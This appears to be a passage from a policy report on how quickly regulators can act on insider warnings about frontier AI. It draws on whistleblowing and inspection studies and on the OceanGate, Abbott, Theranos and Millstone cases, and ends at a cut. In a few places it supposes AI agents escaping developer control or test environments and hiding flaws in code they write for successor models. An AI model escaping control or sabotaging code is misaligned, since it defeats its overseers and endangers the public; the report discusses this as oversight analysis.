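Triage means deciding which reports deserve attention and who should handle them. In fiscal 2023, one SEC office processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals, or about 160 every working day. In April 2024, it had 24 lawyers, including two on temporary assignment, along with accountants, market specialists and other staff, according to the SEC's letter to Senator Grassley (2024). That is roughly seven reports per lawyer per day. Many reports are also of doubtful value. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of the year's 27,000 whistleblower tips to two people.

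An AI regulator would get far fewer reports at first, but the engineer's warning could still arrive among hundreds of complaints about rude chatbots. Someone who knows what a failed capability test means could pick out the warning in minutes. Software can help too. OSHA changed its online form for retaliation complaints so that it automatically sends people to another agency if OSHA is the wrong one. A similar form could help engineers in California find the right office.

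More staff would help less with obtaining evidence, because much of that time is spent waiting for the company to respond. If officials give a developer 14 days to produce its records, they will wait up to 14 days however many experts they employ. Experts can still help by requesting the right records the first time. The person who made the report can also help. In one case the SEC describes, a whistleblower saved the agency a lot of time by explaining complicated transactions, identifying key documents and helping staff prepare subpoenas.

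Agencies don't always seek help from the person who complained. In the inspector general's sample, OSHA interviewed that person in only 38 of 76 cases, and never more than once. Inspectors issued a citation or penalty in 41 of the 65 inspections with interviews and in none of the five without. OSHA replied that this was only a correlation, and five cases are far too few to show whether interviews make a difference. But an AI test is harder to interpret than a missing guardrail, so officials would have more reason to call back the engineer who reported it.

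Expertise could save the most time in technical analysis, but the agencies that might receive AI reports have little of it. SB 53 does not require California's Attorney General or OES to hire anyone who can evaluate a model. The SEC started a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in 2025 with about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers. The unit's AI work has included charging the founder of the start-up Nate with lying to investors about the company's use of AI. Such staff could investigate a false claim about a filter, but they would probably need outside help to test the filter. OSHA has asked for five more AI and data posts, mainly to analyse its own records. The EU's AI Office is better placed, with more than 125 staff in 2025, although many work on subjects other than frontier model safety.

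The SEC's overall workforce has shrunk by 18% since 2024, to roughly 4,000, according to Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. An agency that is losing staff will find it hard to recruit AI specialists, whom frontier developers can pay far more.

The speed of a legal decision depends more on procedure than on expertise. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the workers and ask the employer to remove it. If the employer refuses, the agency has to ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue one without hearing the employer first, but only for up to five days. Good lawyers can prepare the request quickly, but the agency still has to wait for a judge to rule.

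An agency has even less control over how long an appeal takes, so the law should specify whether an order applies in the meantime. An employer that contests an OSHA citation in good faith usually doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case is over. A company about to launch a profitable product could gain a lot from a similar rule. If the order stays in force during the appeal, the company has a reason to want a quick ruling. The European Commission's interim measures would stay in force unless a court suspended them.

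Suppose triage takes 10 days, obtaining evidence 30, analysis 40 and the legal decision 30, for a total of 110 days. Experts who cut triage to 2 days and analysis to 15 would reduce the total to 77, still too late for a launch on day 60. But if the agency could order a temporary stop after triage and a week of checking the engineer's own documents, the stop would take effect on day 9. The strongest reason to hire experts may therefore be that they make an early interim order defensible.

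### How much changes while an agency works

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

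At that pace, time horizons would nearly double in the 97 days California took to get its injunction against Uber and Lyft. They would grow tenfold in a year, and about a hundredfold in the 24 months of an average SEC case. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. A time horizon doesn't measure danger, since a model that can complete software tasks twice as long may be no better at helping somebody make a weapon. But officials who spent two years reviewing a report would be judging a model far weaker than those in use when they finished.

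Companies also replace models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available to selected users on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis noted that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). If an agency had received a report about Fable 5 on the day of its release and met the NRC's 150-day target, it would have finished three days before Fable 5.2 came out.

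Companies work on several models at once, so a model released a few weeks after the previous one may have taken much longer to make. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day stretch of the main training run for its largest model, so the whole run took at least that long. Further training, testing and internal use usually follow. Officials who heard about a dangerous training run on its first day could have about two months to stop it, but an insider is more likely to discover the danger once there is a model to test.

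The time for testing seems to have shrunk. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. By 2025 the company was giving some testers only days, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If a tester finds something alarming near the end of a three-week test, a regulator has almost no time to act before launch.

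Officials can have more time to act when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. If an employee had reported a danger in the first month, an agency that takes 150 days to respond could have acted around the time of the launch. GPT-4 is an old example, though, and companies that now release a new model every few weeks or months may not wait that long.

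### Is a finding out of date when it arrives?

If officials take nine months to prove that the engineer's model gives expert help with biological weapons and that users can get around its filter, the company could answer that it retired the model in the spring and that its successor has a new filter. The finding would be true but of little use, and officials would have to start again with the successor, which the company might also replace before they finish.

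The pace of AI development is a serious objection to testing one model at a time, but an investigation can also show how the company makes decisions. If executives overrode a failed test to keep a release date, they may well do so again. If the company never checked its filter against a persistent user, or had no one independent to review the result, it may well repeat that failure too. These findings remain relevant until the company changes how it works, which it may do far less often than it changes models.

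Regulators in other fields already impose remedies that outlast a particular product. In fiscal 2025, the SEC obtained orders barring 119 people from serving as officers or directors of public companies, whatever those companies sell. An order covering only the engineer's model would have no effect once that model was retired, so an AI regulator could similarly require the developer to get an independent test of every new model before release, or to show a board committee each failed test.

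Practices are harder to prove than test results, however. One overridden test could be a single bad decision, so officials might need records from several launches and interviews with several employees to show a pattern. Companies can also quickly reorganise their safety teams and then argue that the old findings no longer apply. A finding about practices tends to last longer than one about test results but takes more work, and it is most useful to an agency that can temporarily halt the current model while it investigates.

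Old models can also stay dangerous. If a company has published a model's weights, people can keep using it after the developer has moved on to newer models. A finding about that model could still help others prepare. For example, companies that make DNA to order could learn which requests to screen more carefully.

### What a later order can undo

Whether a slow agency is too slow depends on how much of the harm it can still prevent or repair.

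A model that a company runs on its own servers is the easiest case, because the company can withdraw it within hours. In the earlier example of steady fraud over 24 months, an agency that acts in two weeks prevents 98% of the losses, one that takes five months prevents about 79%, and one that takes two years, the SEC's average, prevents none.

No order can recall published weights. Officials could ask websites to remove the files, which might stop casual users. Newer models would gradually overtake the published one, but it would remain just as able to help with a weapon. If publication were 60 days away, an agency could act in time if it moved from inspection to order as quickly as OSHA moves from complaint to inspection. An agency that took 150 days would be about three months late.

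Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and an agency doesn't know in advance when a theft will happen. In the timing model's example, where the theft happens after 180 days on average, an agency that gets the company to improve its security within two weeks has about a 93% chance of acting first. If the agency takes 150 days, the chance is 43%, and if it takes two years, about 2%. These figures assume that better security would stop the thief, which may not be true of a foreign intelligence service.

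People can partly repair the damage done by an escaped agent, a model that has got out of its developer's control and is acting on other computers. Engineers can shut down the servers it uses, cancel its passwords and restore systems from backups. They can't make stolen data secret again, and they may not find every copy of the agent. An escape can be over before an inspector would normally arrive, so the developer and the victims will usually be the ones who stop it. A regulator has a better chance of acting before the next escape, provided an employee reports that the company's test environments are insecure.

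An agency that acts after the first deaths can still save other people if the deaths are spread over time, as when a chatbot encourages some users to harm themselves. A biological weapon could kill many people at once, so officials would need to act before the first misuse, and they can't know when it will happen.

An unsafe model that a company uses only internally is in some ways the most promising case for a regulator. There may be no public victims yet, and the company still controls every copy, so it can stop using the model and go back to an older one. The work the model has already done is harder to deal with. If the model wrote part of the code for its successor, engineers would have to check that code for hidden flaws, and the amount to check grows with every week of use.

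| Harm | What a later order can do | Acting in two weeks | Acting in five months | Acting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady misuse of a hosted model for 24 months | Stop further misuse | Prevents 98% | Prevents about 79% | Prevents none |
| Publication of weights in 60 days | Almost nothing after publication | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Theft of weights, 180 days away on average | Almost nothing after the theft | 93% chance of acting first | 43% chance | 2% chance |
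| Damage by an escaped agent | Help with repairs and prevent a repetition | Probably too late for the first escape | Too late for the first escape | Too late for the first escape |
| Unsafe internal use before a launch six months away | Stop the use and require checks of the model's work | In time for most of it | Just before the launch | Too late |

The two-week column describes a hoped-for response, not a recorded one. OSHA, a large agency, can start looking at nearly every complaint within a week, even with fewer than a thousand inspectors. But those inspectors have decades of written standards for trenches and ladders, and they can often see the violation when they arrive. An official who received the engineer's test results would have to decide how dangerous the model was without a comparable standard. Legislators could specify in advance which failed tests justify a temporary stop,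 so that officials don't have to work it out in the six weeks before a launch.

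## What statistical studies of tips and inspections found

An agency can respond promptly to every warning without making anyone safer. The best evidence on whether tips and inspections reduce harm comes from studies of accounting fraud and workplace injuries, which are common enough for statistical analysis. These studies compare companies that had a whistleblower or an inspector with similar companies that didn't.

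### Penalties and the speed of enforcement

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared US cases of false financial reporting that involved an employee whistleblower with cases that did not. The study identified whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints that employees filed with OSHA, which handles retaliation claims in finance as well as workplace safety. Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

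*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015) summarises an earlier draft, which covered 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. After adjusting for the seriousness of the violation and the type of company, the researchers estimated that a whistleblower added about $77 million to the company's penalties and 22 months to employees' prison sentences. The whole enforcement action also took about 10 months longer, perhaps because officials had more to investigate. A tip can therefore start an investigation sooner but also make it longer, which is a poor trade-off for an official who needs to act before a launch.

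This research could not have found prevention even if it had occurred. Every whistleblower in the 2015 draft complained after the violation had begun, so a complaint could at best interrupt it. Call and colleagues also studied only cases that led to enforcement, which leaves out every tip that officials ignored. Employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavier penalties anyway. The adjustments for seriousness reduce this problem, but they can't account for differences that nobody measured.

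### Do companies behave better when someone might report them?

Deterrence is closer to prevention because it can stop the next violation. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that after a whistleblower's allegation, companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively, compared with other companies. The improvement lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that regulators may start looking at them more closely.

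The sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA from 2003 to 2010. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that it left out whistleblowers who never filed one. Some of the comparison companies may therefore have had whistleblowers too, which would make the measured effect too small. The sample also over-represents companies that treated their whistleblowers badly, or at least seemed to, so it provides little evidence about companies that listened.

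Other biases could make the effect look too large. If employees tend to complain when a company's accounts are at their worst, the accounts would probably improve afterwards even if nobody had complained. Auditors may also be responsible for some of the improvement. Lee and Qin, of the University of Melbourne, found that companies facing whistleblowing allegations pay higher audit fees whether or not the allegations have substance.

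Wilde studied companies after somebody had reported them. Researchers have used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to study whether the mere possibility of a report deters fraud. Under the act, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties that result from their information. Berger and Lee explain that the law is hard to evaluate because it applied to all US public companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

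Some states already rewarded people who reported accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so Dodd-Frank's whistleblower provision added less risk for those companies than for others. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared the two groups and concluded that whistleblower programmes motivate managers to prevent and avoid fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. In an earlier dissertation, Lee estimated that exposure to the state laws cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found significantly less reporting fraud after the SEC's programme began.

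The comparison depends on the two groups being alike in other ways. Pension funds choose their investments, and the 2008 financial crisis came just before the law. If the crisis affected one group's accounts more than the other's, the recovery could look like deterrence. But Dodd-Frank probably also deterred some fraud in the comparison group, so the difference between the groups may understate the law's full effect. Fraud is also hard to measure, because a successful programme can raise the number of frauds regulators detect while the true number falls.

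These results support the idea that a credible threat of reporting changes behaviour. But SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers a reward, and a developer with a legal but dangerous model has far less to fear from California than a fraudulent company has from the SEC.

### Does protecting workers make workplaces safer?

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) provides the best evidence that protecting people who report a risk can reduce the risk itself. American employers can normally fire a worker for any reason, but from the 1970s onwards, courts in many states created an exception that came to protect workers who reported illegal conditions or claimed compensation for an injury. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. A court could adopt it only when a suitable case came along, so the timing had little to do with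 local politics or the economy, which makes the paper's comparison between states more convincing.

Injury rates fell by 11% to 13% in states that adopted the exception. The decline appeared by the following year and lasted several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules, which suggests that they removed hazards rather than just hiding injuries. The researchers measured injuries mainly by counting inspections that OSHA must carry out after a death or the hospitalisation of several workers, and also used separate records of workplace deaths.

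Whistleblower laws passed by state legislatures had weaker effects. In the simplest comparison, injuries fell by about 8%, but adding controls changed the estimate. According to the version published in 2024, these laws improved safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. Most of the laws allowed a fired worker to recover only compensation, whereas the court-made rule also allowed punitive damages, which can be much larger.

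The court-made rule protected compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, so some employers may have improved safety because injuries had become more expensive. The study can't separate this effect from the fear of being reported to OSHA. That fear also depended on OSHA's power to inspect and fine the employer. The same protection would probably deter an AI company less if the agency receiving reports had no power to act against it.

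*Does Whistleblowing Protection Save Lives?* (Yeboah, Gerged and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a much broader sample of 18,303 annual observations of companies in 60 countries. It linked stronger whistleblower protection to injury rates about 23% below the average, and the link was stronger where public institutions were better. However, companies that strengthen protection may improve safety in other ways at the same time. Yeboah and colleagues tried to address this partly by using Dodd-Frank as a natural experiment, but that law rewards whistleblowers for reporting financial violations, so it is a doubtful test of how protection affects injuries.

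### What random inspections prevent

Inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors go where they expect trouble. OSHA, for example, targets dangerous industries and workplaces (Singleton and Li, 2017, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*). A simple comparison would find more injuries at inspected workplaces and might suggest that inspections cause injuries.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or company survival.

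In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a federal programme that also allocated some inspections at random. It covered workplaces outside construction with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% reduction. These figures imply that a typical workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries over those five years without an inspection.

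Using machine learning, the researchers also estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have averted nearly as many. These estimates rely on predictions rather than an experiment, but they suggest that an agency can prevent much more harm without hiring more inspectors.

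An AI company's first catastrophe is hard to predict because there are no earlier ones to predict it from. OSHA has a similar problem. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that choosing workplaces to inspect by past injury rates alone misses those with hazards that have not yet caused grave harm. A tip can reveal such hazards. The safety engineer's report of the failed test would alert officials to a danger that appears in no accident statistics.

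### Inspections that follow a complaint

Random inspections show what a visit achieves at a typical eligible workplace. A protected disclosure leads inspectors to a workplace where somebody already thinks something is wrong. The benefit could be larger there, because there may be more to fix. It could also be smaller if workers often complain about minor problems, or if the employer learns of the complaint and fixes the hazard before the inspector arrives.

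That benefit is hard to measure. Suppose a factory normally has ten injuries a year, then has fifteen in a bad year, and a worker complains. If the number returns to ten after an inspection, a before-and-after comparison would show that the inspection prevented five injuries, though the number might have fallen without it. Comparing the factory with others that had no complaint may instead understate the benefit, because the factory may have been more dangerous all along.

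Heese and Leonelli (2025) avoided part of this problem in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. OSHA normally issues a press release when it imposes a penalty above a threshold, typically $40,000. The study covered 554 press releases about penalties no more than $30,000 above the threshold. The comparison group was the same industry in other counties of the same state, where inspections at about the same time had led to penalties below the threshold. Both groups had inspections, so they differed mainly in publicity.

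Tips rose by about 15% in the six months after a press release, or roughly 400 additional tips in all. The increase came mainly after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and in states with strong unions, where workers may fear retaliation less. The extra tips led to an estimated 172 more inspections, which uncovered 845 violations, or about five per inspection, so the tips were not mostly false alarms.

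Heese and Leonelli also estimate that there were 144 fewer injuries over the following 18 months. This would be the most direct evidence that tips prevent harm, but it is the least certain part of the study. The paper reports the fall in injuries as 0.48%, but its arithmetic produces 144 only if the fall was 48%. A fall of almost half seems too large to come from 15% more tips. Some employers may also have made their workplaces safer because they read about a competitor's fine, without any tip, an effect that earlier research on OSHA's press releases had found. The study is therefore good evidence that more tips lead inspectors to real violations, but weaker evidence of how many injuries the tips prevented.

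Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied what happened when workers became more afraid to complain. Between 2008 and 2013, US counties joined Secure Communities, a programme under which local agencies shared arrested people's fingerprints with immigration authorities. After a county joined, Hispanic workers there had more reason to avoid the government, even if they were citizens, because a friend or relative might be deported. Counties joined at different times, so the researchers could compare changes across counties and across industries with different shares of Hispanic workers.

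They estimated that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% and raised injuries by at least 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Safety violations also increased. Complaints and injuries did not change in workplaces where a union represented the workers and could help them complain anonymously. A later version of the paper, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), concludes that employers most likely put less effort into safety because they expected fewer complaints.

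Immigration enforcement might have raised injuries in other ways, for example by making workers less willing to refuse a dangerous task. Still, of these studies, this one probably comes closest to isolating the deterrent effect of complaints. It also found that complaints were generally more common where injuries had been more common the year before, but that this pattern reversed in workplaces with many Hispanic workers. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety. If an AI developer's employees report nothing, a regulator can't tell whether they see no danger or are too frightened to mention it.

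### Problems that companies fix themselves

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 public companies. In a summary of the research, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they conclude that a high number of reports often reflects managers' efforts to catch problems before they lead to lawsuits or regulatory violations.

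Perhaps internal reports let managers fix problems early. Or perhaps well-run companies both encourage reports and get into less trouble, in which case forcing a badly run company to open a hotline would achieve little. Observing which companies receive many reports is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, legislators should not treat a high number of internal reports at an AI developer as proof that it is unusually dangerous. If they did, executives would have a reason to discourage reports.

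### How much carries over to AI

Researchers could measure the effect of inspections on injuries because injuries are common. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 1,850 injuries in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose ten uninspected AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Together they would cause one every ten years on average. Even if inspections halved the risk at ten other developers, researchers would need around 470 years of data to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

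The 9% reduction also depended on inspectors who had written standards, a right to inspect and the power to fine, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of an office that can only receive and forward reports. The EU's AI Office has powers more like OSHA's, but far less experience of what to look for.

AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, because there are few enough frontier developers for one agency to examine them all, whereas OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of American workplaces each year. Each tip could also matter more, since a single unsafe model may put more people at risk than a single unsafe factory. Both are reasons to think that AI inspections could work, but the workplace studies can't confirm them.

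A study of AI disclosures would have to measure warning signs instead of catastrophes. Researchers could count releases that breached a company's own safety rules, filters that failed an independent test, or AI models that escaped their test environments. These events are more common than catastrophes, and officials could observe them before anyone was hurt. Companies might improve whatever researchers counted while leaving other dangers alone, so independent testers would need to vary their tests.

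Agencies would also have to record every report, including those they set aside, to avoid the gap in the research on financial penalties. For each report, they should note the danger it described, the evidence provided, whether managers already knew, and whether an independent test confirmed the claim. They would also need to record any change the company made before officials contacted it, since researchers might otherwise credit an inspection for a decision the company had already made. Researchers would need the same safety measurements for models that nobody had reported.

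Some random selection would make the results much more convincing. An agency could investigate all urgent reports and, if it lacked the staff to pursue all the others, choose among them at random. It could also randomly choose which new models receive a full independent test. Because there are so few developers, it would have to randomise over models rather than companies. A developer might then prepare every model more carefully because any of them could be chosen, which would be good for safety but make the effect of the tests look smaller than it was.

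Getting the data may be the hardest part of a similar study of AI disclosures. Heese and Leonelli could do their study because OSHA released records of more than a million tips under freedom of information law. Researchers can't get reports made under SB 53 that way, so they would need confidential access to trace what happened to a model after a warning.

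## What happened when insiders warned regulators in other industries

Nobody can yet trace an AI warning from an employee's message to a change at the company, but investigators have reconstructed some older warnings in other industries almost day by day. Insiders told US agencies about problems with a submersible and an infant formula plant, but officials failed to act in time. Insiders' warnings about a blood-testing company and a nuclear power station led to a halt, though only after long delays.

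### OceanGate: a complaint that nobody investigated

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company in Washington State that planned to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. On 18 January 2018 he gave managers an inspection report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he argued for more hull tests, and on 23 January the company fired him, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

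On 6 February Lochridge complained to OSHA under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who raise safety problems. OSHA therefore had to decide whether OceanGate had fired him unlawfully. The Coast Guard was responsible for deciding whether the submersible was safe, but Lochridge did not contact it himself.

On 26 February an OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard official about the case, but the official no longer monitored such complaints and never received the message. The investigator had a large backlog and never started investigating, even after both sides had submitted evidence. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of sharing confidential information with OSHA. He withdrew his complaint on 13 December, 310 days after filing it, because of the emotional toll and the lack of progress. The day before, OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush,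 had taken the submersible down to 3,939 metres alone.

The submersible, by then called Titan, imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four other people. After the complaint arrived, the agencies had more than five years to act before anyone was harmed. The process failed because the warning did not reach the body with jurisdiction over vessels, and the agency that received it never investigated.

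It is less certain that a prompt investigation would have saved anyone. Lochridge had warned about Titan's first hull, which OceanGate retired after finding a large crack in 2019. The hull that imploded in 2023 was a later one, so an order to test the first might have been irrelevant by then. But the company's habits continued. The U.S. Coast Guard listed poor design and testing among the causes of the disaster, along with a workplace where people feared losing their jobs for raising safety concerns. It concluded that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its Titanic trips.

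Coast Guard officials would also have had to work out which rules they could enforce. OceanGate had not registered or certified Titan anywhere, and the submersible dived in international waters. The company called its paying passengers "mission specialists" and exploited vague research-vessel rules that regulators had written with surface ships in mind. An AI developer could try to use the EU AI Act's research exemption in a similar way.

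Because of the lost email, OSHA now sends these complaints to a group address that Coast Guard staff monitor full time. The investigators also recommended that the two agencies agree in writing on what to do when a hazard needs immediate action while a retaliation case is still open.

### Abbott: a year from inbox to recall

Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, made powdered infant formula. On 16 February 2021, a lawyer for a worker there sent the Department of Labor a complaint alleging that the plant was breaking food safety rules. Three days later, the department forwarded it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had clear authority over the plant. An FDA employee covering a vacant post archived the email by mistake. Staff found it in June 2022, after a journalist asked about it, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection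 and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024).

The FDA therefore did not know about the complaint when it sent an inspector to the plant for a routine visit in September 2021. On the day the visit began, the agency learned that a 24-day-old baby who had consumed formula from the plant had a Cronobacter infection, which is rare and can kill infants. Nobody told the inspection team about the infection until the visit was over.

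The worker tried again in October, when the lawyer sent copies of the disclosure by courier to seven officials and also emailed some of them. The copies for the agency's most senior leaders never reached them, apparently because of staffing problems in the mailroom, and the staff who read the email had no procedure for forwarding it to those leaders. The leaders saw the disclosure almost four months later.

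Staff started planning an inspection when the second complaint arrived by email on 21 October 2021, but they did not interview the worker until 22 December. They postponed a visit scheduled for 3 January because of a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant. The inspection began on 31 January 2022, 102 days after the email arrived.

Swabs suggested Cronobacter within a week of the inspector's arrival and confirmed it a week later. On 17 February Abbott recalled several products and stopped production. The recall came 363 days after the FDA received the first complaint and 119 days after the second. Of those 119 days, 86% had passed before an inspector entered the building.

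The FDA counted four babies who were hospitalised with Cronobacter after consuming formula from the plant. Three of them, including the only two who died, fell ill after the October complaint arrived. But genetic tests never matched bacteria from the plant to bacteria from a sick child, and samples were not available for every baby. The babies might have caught the infection elsewhere, so it is unclear whether a faster response would have saved lives.

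The FDA had the power to require a recall if contaminated formula posed a risk to health. It lacked detailed procedures for using that power, but this made no difference because Abbott agreed to act. In 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed its recommendation to write those procedures as unimplemented. The FDA also could not require manufacturers to report contaminated batches they caught before shipping. Similarly, SB 53 does not require a developer to report a failed test.

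In fiscal 2021 the FDA had only 19 staff working on infant formula, five of them in the office that carries out inspections. In its own review, the FDA (2022) found that investigators received little training specific to formula plants, and that gaps in scientific knowledge of Cronobacter hindered the agency's response.

Stopping production also caused harm. The plant made about 40% of Abbott's American formula, and Abbott had about 40% of the market, so the plant supplied around 16% of the country's formula. The recall worsened a shortage that was especially dangerous for babies who needed specialised formula. FDA officials had to weigh the risk of contamination against the risk that babies would have nothing suitable to eat. In the timing model, this would raise C, the cost of an order. An AI regulator could face the same problem if hospitals or power companies depended on the AI model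 it wanted to stop.

### Theranos: three days to an inspection, nine months to a ban

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It began selling tests to the public in 2013. In March 2014 an employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulators. He asked about how Theranos handled proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyse samples from outside to prove their results are accurate. An official replied that the practice he described would break the rules. However, the laboratory was in California, and federal inspectors did not arrive for another 18 months.

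Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories, on 19 September 2015. Inspectors arrived three days later. CMS described their visit as a "recertification and complaint survey", so the laboratory may have been due for an inspection anyway, and Cheung's letter may have mainly affected what the inspectors looked for.

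Inspectors finished at the site on 20 November 2015. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy", a legal category for violations that have caused serious harm or are likely to cause it at any time. G2 Intelligence reported that the company had 10 days to submit a plan of correction. CMS found its responses unacceptable, threatened sanctions in March and imposed them on 7 July, 292 days after Cheung's complaint.

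The sanctions against Theranos included a fine and the loss of its laboratory's certificate, according to the company. They also banned its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running any laboratory for at least two years, Fortune (2016) reported. Theranos closed its remaining laboratories in October 2016.

The FDA's delay came mostly before it entered the Abbott plant, whereas CMS took most of its time after inspecting the laboratory, when it wrote up its findings and gave the company chances to reply. CMS could have moved faster, because the law on laboratories lets officials suspend or limit a certificate before a hearing if there is an imminent and serious risk to health.

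Regulators could act against Theranos for breaking ordinary quality rules, without proving that its technology was a fraud. For example, the laboratory had no documentation of any quality control procedures before 15 May 2014, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. In a statement published by KQED, Theranos pointed out that the inspectors had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including cheating on proficiency tests. Insiders had directed attention to the right laboratory, but some of the violations that closed it differed from those they had described. An AI engineer's report could be useful in the same way even if officials could not confirm every detail.

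The sanctions on Theranos interrupted harm that had gone on for more than two years. A leaked inspection report showed that, in one six-month period, 81 patients received results from blood tests without adequate quality control (Fortune, 2016). Arizona's attorney general later counted about 176,000 customers in that state alone, and Theranos voided or corrected about a tenth of their results.

Juries convicted Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, in 2022. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and a $452 million restitution order in *USA v. Holmes* (2025), more than nine years after Cheung's complaint. Laboratory regulators had stopped the testing in less than a tenth of that time.

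### Millstone: a reactor that did not restart

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut. In 1992 he noticed that workers at its oldest reactor, Unit 1, moved all the fuel into a storage pool whenever they refuelled, although the plant's safety documents assumed they would normally move about a third. They had also moved it sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed. A pool with more and hotter fuel heats up faster if its cooling system fails.

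Galatis spent about two years pressing his managers before he took the problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He found that officials there had known about the practice for years and had not stopped it. In August 1995 he and an activist group formally petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence.

Millstone's Unit 1 shut down for routine refuelling in November 1995. In December the NRC required the company to show, before restarting it, that the plant complied with its licence. Engineers checking the rest of the station found more departures from the safety documents, and by the end of March 1996 the other two reactors had also shut down. The NRC's commissioners then insisted on voting before any of the reactors could operate again. Unit 3 returned to service in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never restarted.

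The NRC kept Unit 1 closed by using a planned pause to make the company prove that the plant was ready, so it did not have to order a running reactor to stop. A law requiring approval before an AI model's release would shift the burden of proof in a similar way. Officials would not have to show that a release was dangerous, and a slow review would delay the launch instead of letting it go ahead.

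At first, the NRC had the power to act but was unwilling to use it. Its officials understood the practice but tolerated it, partly because a plant with enough cooling can safely move all of its fuel, and other plants did so. Galatis's best argument was that Millstone was breaking its own licence conditions, so he didn't have to prove that an accident was likely.

Nobody is known to have been hurt at Millstone, so it is the only one of the four cases in which regulators acted before any harm. No one can know whether regulators prevented an accident, and the risk from the fuel pool may have been small. The shutdown cost the company more than $1 billion. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes that included giving regulators false information, which suggests the problems went well beyond one pool.

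| Case | Warning reached a regulator | Outcome | Response time | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
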